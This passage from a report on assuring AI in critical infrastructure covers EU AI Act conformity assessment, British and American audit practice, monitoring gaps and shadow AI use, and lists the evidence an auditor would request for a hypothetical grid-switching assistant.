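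Nuclear safety cases contain estimated probabilities of events, such as a pump failing or a protection system being called on, and a reviewer can challenge each estimate. A combined confidence score would estimate how far to trust the whole argument. Following the ONR report's recommendation to begin with the whole system would involve finding out which component has to compensate when the AI is wrong, rather than calculating such a score.

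A regulator would have trouble acting on a score alone. In the earlier calculation, confidence in the grid assistant was held down to 0.788 mainly because operators might not understand its reasons. Suppose a rival product had 0.60 for prediction, 0.60 for its monitor, 0.99 for audit and 0.95 for explanation. The same formula gives 0.790. Although the scores are nearly equal, the first company might need a better screen and more operator training before approval, while the second would need a better model.

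## Conformity assessment in the European Union and independent audit in Britain and the United States

Power grids, water networks and telecoms have no approval regime for AI as developed as EASA's. In the European Union, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service. Britain and the United States rely more on voluntary standards and on audits that companies commission themselves.

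### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks and data centres. According to DATUREX's *Recital 55*, legislators included these uses because a failure could endanger lives and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life. Railways and aviation are not on the list because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

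In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

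The table applies this wording to five systems. The first is an example from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, and the classifications of the other four are inferences.

| AI system | High-risk as a listed use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Grid assistant that recommends switching to relieve overloads | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent damage and blackouts |
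| Assistant that recommends switching only to reduce energy losses | Probably, if bad advice could cause a dangerous failure | The exclusion for optimisation does not cover such systems |
| Tool that formats maintenance reports | Probably not | It has no safety purpose, and its errors are unlikely to endanger anyone |
| AI that reschedules trains | No | Railways are not on the list |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help companies apply the definition. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented the draft on 19 May with no formal timetable for adoption, and the final version will not be binding. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once.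 But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so the grid assistant's provider could not avoid the duties merely because an operator makes the final decision.

The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027. They would have begun on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

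Systems already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the grid company introduced its assistant in November 2027, it would be exempt at first, but an identical assistant introduced in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

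### How the duties match the four parts

The Act has no single article for each part of assurance, but its requirements touch all four.

| Part | Articles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive risk model | 9 | Identify and estimate foreseeable risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Runtime monitor | 14, 15, 26 and 72 | Let the people overseeing the system detect anomalies and stop it, make it robust, and monitor it in use |
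| Audit records | 12, 19 and 26 | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Explanation | 13 and 14 | Help the company using the system interpret its output, and make its staff aware of its limits and of automation bias |

Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, but a provider could comply with a well-maintained hazard analysis and no live risk estimate.

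The match is weakest for runtime monitoring. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market. This could reveal over several months that warnings reach operators too late, but it could not warn an operator that a line will overheat in 12 minutes. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but does not require a separate monitor. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

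The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a grid. If the assistant gave bad advice in a July heatwave and engineers didn't discover it until the following June, the logs might already be gone. The provider has to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents.

None of these articles sets a numerical limit on failures. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito link the Act's requirements to measurable indicators, such as the share of events logged, the completeness of the audit trail, the time a person needs to intervene and whether an override is available. They tried the approach on a clinical decision-support system under simulated stress.

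Such indicators make compliance easier to check, but a good score may be weak evidence of safety. The grid assistant would score perfectly for override availability, since operators can always ignore its advice. In the invented approval, operators still accepted 40 of 100 unsafe recommendations.

### Assessment by the provider

A provider of infrastructure AI may assess its own system. Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every listed use except biometrics, so no notified body takes part. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. Under Annex VI, the provider:

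1. checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets them
3. checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If the grid company developed the assistant itself, it would be judging its own evidence about a system for its own control room.

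The 2026 amendment left this procedure in place. Its new list of AI systems that notified bodies can assess covers biometrics and certain regulated products but has no category for infrastructure. The Commission could later extend outside assessment to infrastructure. If product law also covers the AI, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment, the provider instead follows that law's procedure, which may involve a notified body.

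Internal control makes practical sense because the provider knows the system best and few outside certifiers have experience with infrastructure AI. But people tend to miss faults in their own reasoning. In the invented approval, independent reviewers discovered that the assistant and its check read the network layout from the same file. Under internal control, nobody outside the company would have to look for such a fault before the assistant entered service. National authorities can demand the documentation, but they might not do so until something has gone wrong.

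Outsiders will also find it hard to learn which systems exist, because providers register infrastructure systems at national level instead of in the EU's public database. National authorities also supervise these systems, even when one company supplies both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it. The amendment makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising most other systems that come from the same company as their model.

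When a company builds on someone else's AI, the amended Act requires a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. But if a grid company turns an ordinary AI office assistant into a high-risk system, the grid company becomes the provider. The original developer does not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly ruled out such a change. The grid company would then have to assess a system whose development it could not examine.

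### Two exemptions for infrastructure

Some organisations, including public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use high-risk AI. This would normally apply to a grid company, but Article 27(1) exempts infrastructure systems.

The exemption matters if the grid assistant keeps recommending that operators cut off the same district. A rights assessment would require the company to identify who is likely to be affected and plan how to handle complaints. Article 9 still requires the provider to consider foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but a provider in another country may know little about that district.

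Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain the role of a listed high-risk system in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right also excludes infrastructure systems, so a household in the disconnected district could not use it to find out why it lost power. Legislators may have made the exception because many grid decisions concern equipment rather than individuals, but a decision about a circuit breaker can still affect thousands of people.

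Operators must still receive enough information to interpret the assistant's output. For infrastructure, the Act therefore supports explanations to the AI's users much more than to people affected by the results.

### Standards and certificates

Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical criteria. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system conforms to the requirements the standard covers. The European Union cited delays in preparing these standards as one reason for amending the Act, and the amended text requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay. No completed set covering the high-risk requirements appears to be available yet.

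Infrastructure providers may use internal control whether or not standards exist. Without standards, each provider must decide what counts as an appropriate level of accuracy. One provider might accept one unsafe recommendation in 1,000 and another might accept one in 100, and both could sign the same declaration of conformity.

Some companies may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* describes as a standard for AI management systems, covering documentation, monitoring and improvement. An outside certifier can confirm that an organisation has such processes and follows them, but the certificate does not establish that any particular product is safe. A vendor could hold the same certificate for two versions of the grid assistant, even if one were ten times as likely as the other to give unsafe advice. ISO/IEC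 42001 is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification gives no presumption of conformity.

Good processes still help, because a company that tracks versions and investigates errors is more likely to find its mistakes. In an assurance case, the certificate could support a subclaim about how the vendor manages changes, but evidence about overloads would have to come from tests of the assistant.

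According to ANSI, no single standard yet covers all of AI risk assessment for operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes how conventional safety functions can keep AI-controlled equipment safe, much like the separate protection systems in nuclear plants. A joint working group is turning the report into a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

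### Auditors in Britain

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, and its government hopes a market for independent assurance will help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Specialist third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (December 2026), from the technology trade association techUK, deals directly with essential services.

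| | DSIT's roadmap | techUK's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Develop a framework of the skills auditors need | Train regulators, buyers and practitioners, and offer flexible routes to certification |
| Access | Have a consortium decide what information auditors need | Make assurance evidence reusable and use procurement as a checkpoint |
| Independence | Encourage outside firms to verify systems | Not among the five areas or four government priorities that techUK lists |

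Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that assurance companies struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards. Infrastructure also requires industrial expertise. ANSI observes that industrial engineers may know little about validating AI, while AI specialists may not know industrial safety standards. A grid audit would probably need a power engineer, a machine-learning specialist and someone who studies how operators make decisions.

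Buyers also have no easy way to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Burges Salmon notes that the UK Accreditation Service does not accredit the existing certifications for AI assurance. ICAEW describes proposals for checking the quality of assurance services in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is now working to develop the profession.

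Access determines what an auditor can find. An auditor who could only send test cases to the grid assistant could count its unsafe recommendations, but would need the configuration files to discover that two safeguards shared a source. Wiggin (2025) reports that the consortium will consider technical ways to give auditors access, as well as government-backed guidelines on sharing information. Neither would oblige a vendor to cooperate. Most infrastructure organisations buy their AI, according to techUK, so a grid company's best chance to secure access is before it signs the contract.

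techUK also wants the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. It would leave AI oversight to the existing sector regulators, who would publish shared expectations for assurance.

Independence is harder to obtain through a contract, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a process for outside assessors that includes interviews, a rubric of good practice and a standard report. They use outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest, although internal assessors may have better access to data. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could qualify.

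Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which examines results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it. That help can create a new conflict of interest, because an assessor who recommends a redesign of the grid assistant's monitor and later assesses the result is partly judging their own advice. The grid company could avoid this by having one firm advise on improvements and another do the final review.

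The process has had only early testing. Kim and colleagues applied it to a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found the process usable and able to reveal problems specific to each system, but neither system resembled those used in a control room.

### American guidance and gaps in monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Profiles adapt the framework to particular sectors or uses. ANSI describes the profile for critical infrastructure as still in development, so auditors cannot yet use it as a settled list of criteria.

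In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where there is a good case, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. The principles are not binding and do not set a threshold for passing an audit.

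NIST examined monitoring after deployment in a March 2026 report, AI 800-4, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. According to ExecutiveGov, it divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and societal impact. It also identifies several gaps:

- There is little research on feedback loops between people and AI.
- Organisations keep fragmented logs across different systems.
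- It is difficult to detect when performance gets worse over time.
- Monitoring tools lack widely accepted standards.
- Organisations have few ways to share information about incidents.
- There are not enough qualified specialists.

When logs are split across systems, events can appear in the wrong order. Suppose the control system logs an alarm at 15:41:50, and the assistant's software logs the operator's switching action at 15:42:10. If the assistant's clock was 40 seconds fast, the operator acted 20 seconds before the alarm, although the timestamps put the action 20 seconds after it. An investigator who did not know about the clock error would wrongly conclude that the operator had ignored the warning.

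Feedback loops can make rejection rates misleading. If operators came to trust the assistant more, they could reject its advice less often even as the advice got worse.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. Such a general proof cannot show whether a particular monitor works or how often a particular system will fail.

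### AI that staff use without approval

An audit of the grid assistant covers only the AI that the company knows about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators about "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use outside the organisation's controls. Only one operator, which had blocked unapproved tools early, reported none. Several interviewees warned that blocking can push employees onto personal phones, where the operator cannot see what they do.

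Most of this use involved public chatbots for drafting, research and coding. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. One operator's data-protection software recorded more than 1,300 events in a month. The leaders interviewed reported no major incidents, no safety-critical use and no unapproved agents. This is weak evidence that such use does not exist, because they also said they could not see everything their staff did.

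Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three ways AI escapes an organisation's checks. Employees use public AI services, suppliers add AI features to approved software, and technically skilled staff install or build their own tools. Suppliers can add AI features without any employee breaking a rule. One interviewee said that vendors change the underlying model whenever they want, without disclosing which version is in use.

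A grid operator who is unsure about a recommendation might describe it to a chatbot on a phone, and accept it after the chatbot replies that the plan looks safe. The company's log would show that the operator read the system's explanation for three minutes and then approved the action, but it would not record the chatbot's influence. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the explanation had persuaded the operator.

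If the grid company's operators secretly consulted a chatbot in 20% of cases, equally often whether or not the official records were complete, an investigator could fully reconstruct only 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 74% of decisions. The company's records score would still be 92%, because it counts only gaps in the expected records and nobody expected a record of the chatbot.

Unapproved chatbot use can also invalidate earlier evidence. The simulator trials measured how often operators rejected unsafe advice without outside help, and a chatbot could make them more or less likely to reject it. An engineer might also use one to draft the hazard analysis, adding errors to a document that the auditor takes as expert judgement.

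Many of the Australian operators were trying to replace public chatbots with approved tools, which would help auditors if those tools kept logs. Operators would also need a way to admit unapproved use without punishment, since an auditor is unlikely to discover a chatbot conversation on a private phone otherwise.

### Evidence an auditor would request for the grid assistant

The following list combines the legal documents with the technical evidence that the assistant's safety claim needs.

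| Evidence | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Intended use, operating domain and reasons for the legal classification | Whether operators use the assistant for anything else, such as restoring supply after a blackout |
| Hazard analysis and assurance case | Whether they cover operator errors and shared causes of failure, and whether anyone has left an objection unanswered |
| Past predictions and what happened afterwards | Calibration on ordinary days, in heatwaves and during line outages, each assessed separately |
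| Tests of the monitor and the independent check | Missed cases, false alarms, reaction times and behaviour when both receive the same wrong data |
| Simulator trials | How often operators accept safe and unsafe advice, and whether the trials match the screen and staffing now in use |
| Audit records and clock settings | Whether the auditor can rebuild a decision and put events from different systems in order |
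| Versions and changes since the tests | Whether the tested version is the one in service, and who decided which tests to repeat |
| Supplier contracts and update notices | Whether a supplier can change a model without warning, and what access the contract gives auditors |
| Incidents, overrides and drills without the assistant | Whether the company investigates patterns, and whether operators can still manage alone |
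| List of AI tools and features, network logs and confidential staff interviews | Whether other AI influences decisions or safety documents |
| Technical documentation, monitoring plan and declaration of conformity | Whether the legal file describes the system that operators really use |

The auditor should choose the samples, because a company could otherwise supply its best records. If 59 randomly chosen recommendations can all be reconstructed, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records have gaps. At the grid company's reconstruction rate of 92%, about five of the 59 would fail.

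An auditor who samples only from the assistant's log cannot find events that the log missed, so the auditor should also start from an independent source. Protection equipment keeps its own record of overloads, and the auditor could select some of those and look for the matching entries in the assistant's log. If an overload occurred while the assistant was in use and the log has no entry for that time, the company has to explain why.

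Finally, the auditor needs to run test cases that the developers have not seen. These should include old readings, a wrong network layout and two lines out of service, and should all be run with the monitor and the independent check on. The auditor could then repeat some cases with operators at the controls, to see whether they notice when the assistant and its safeguards are wrong at the same time.
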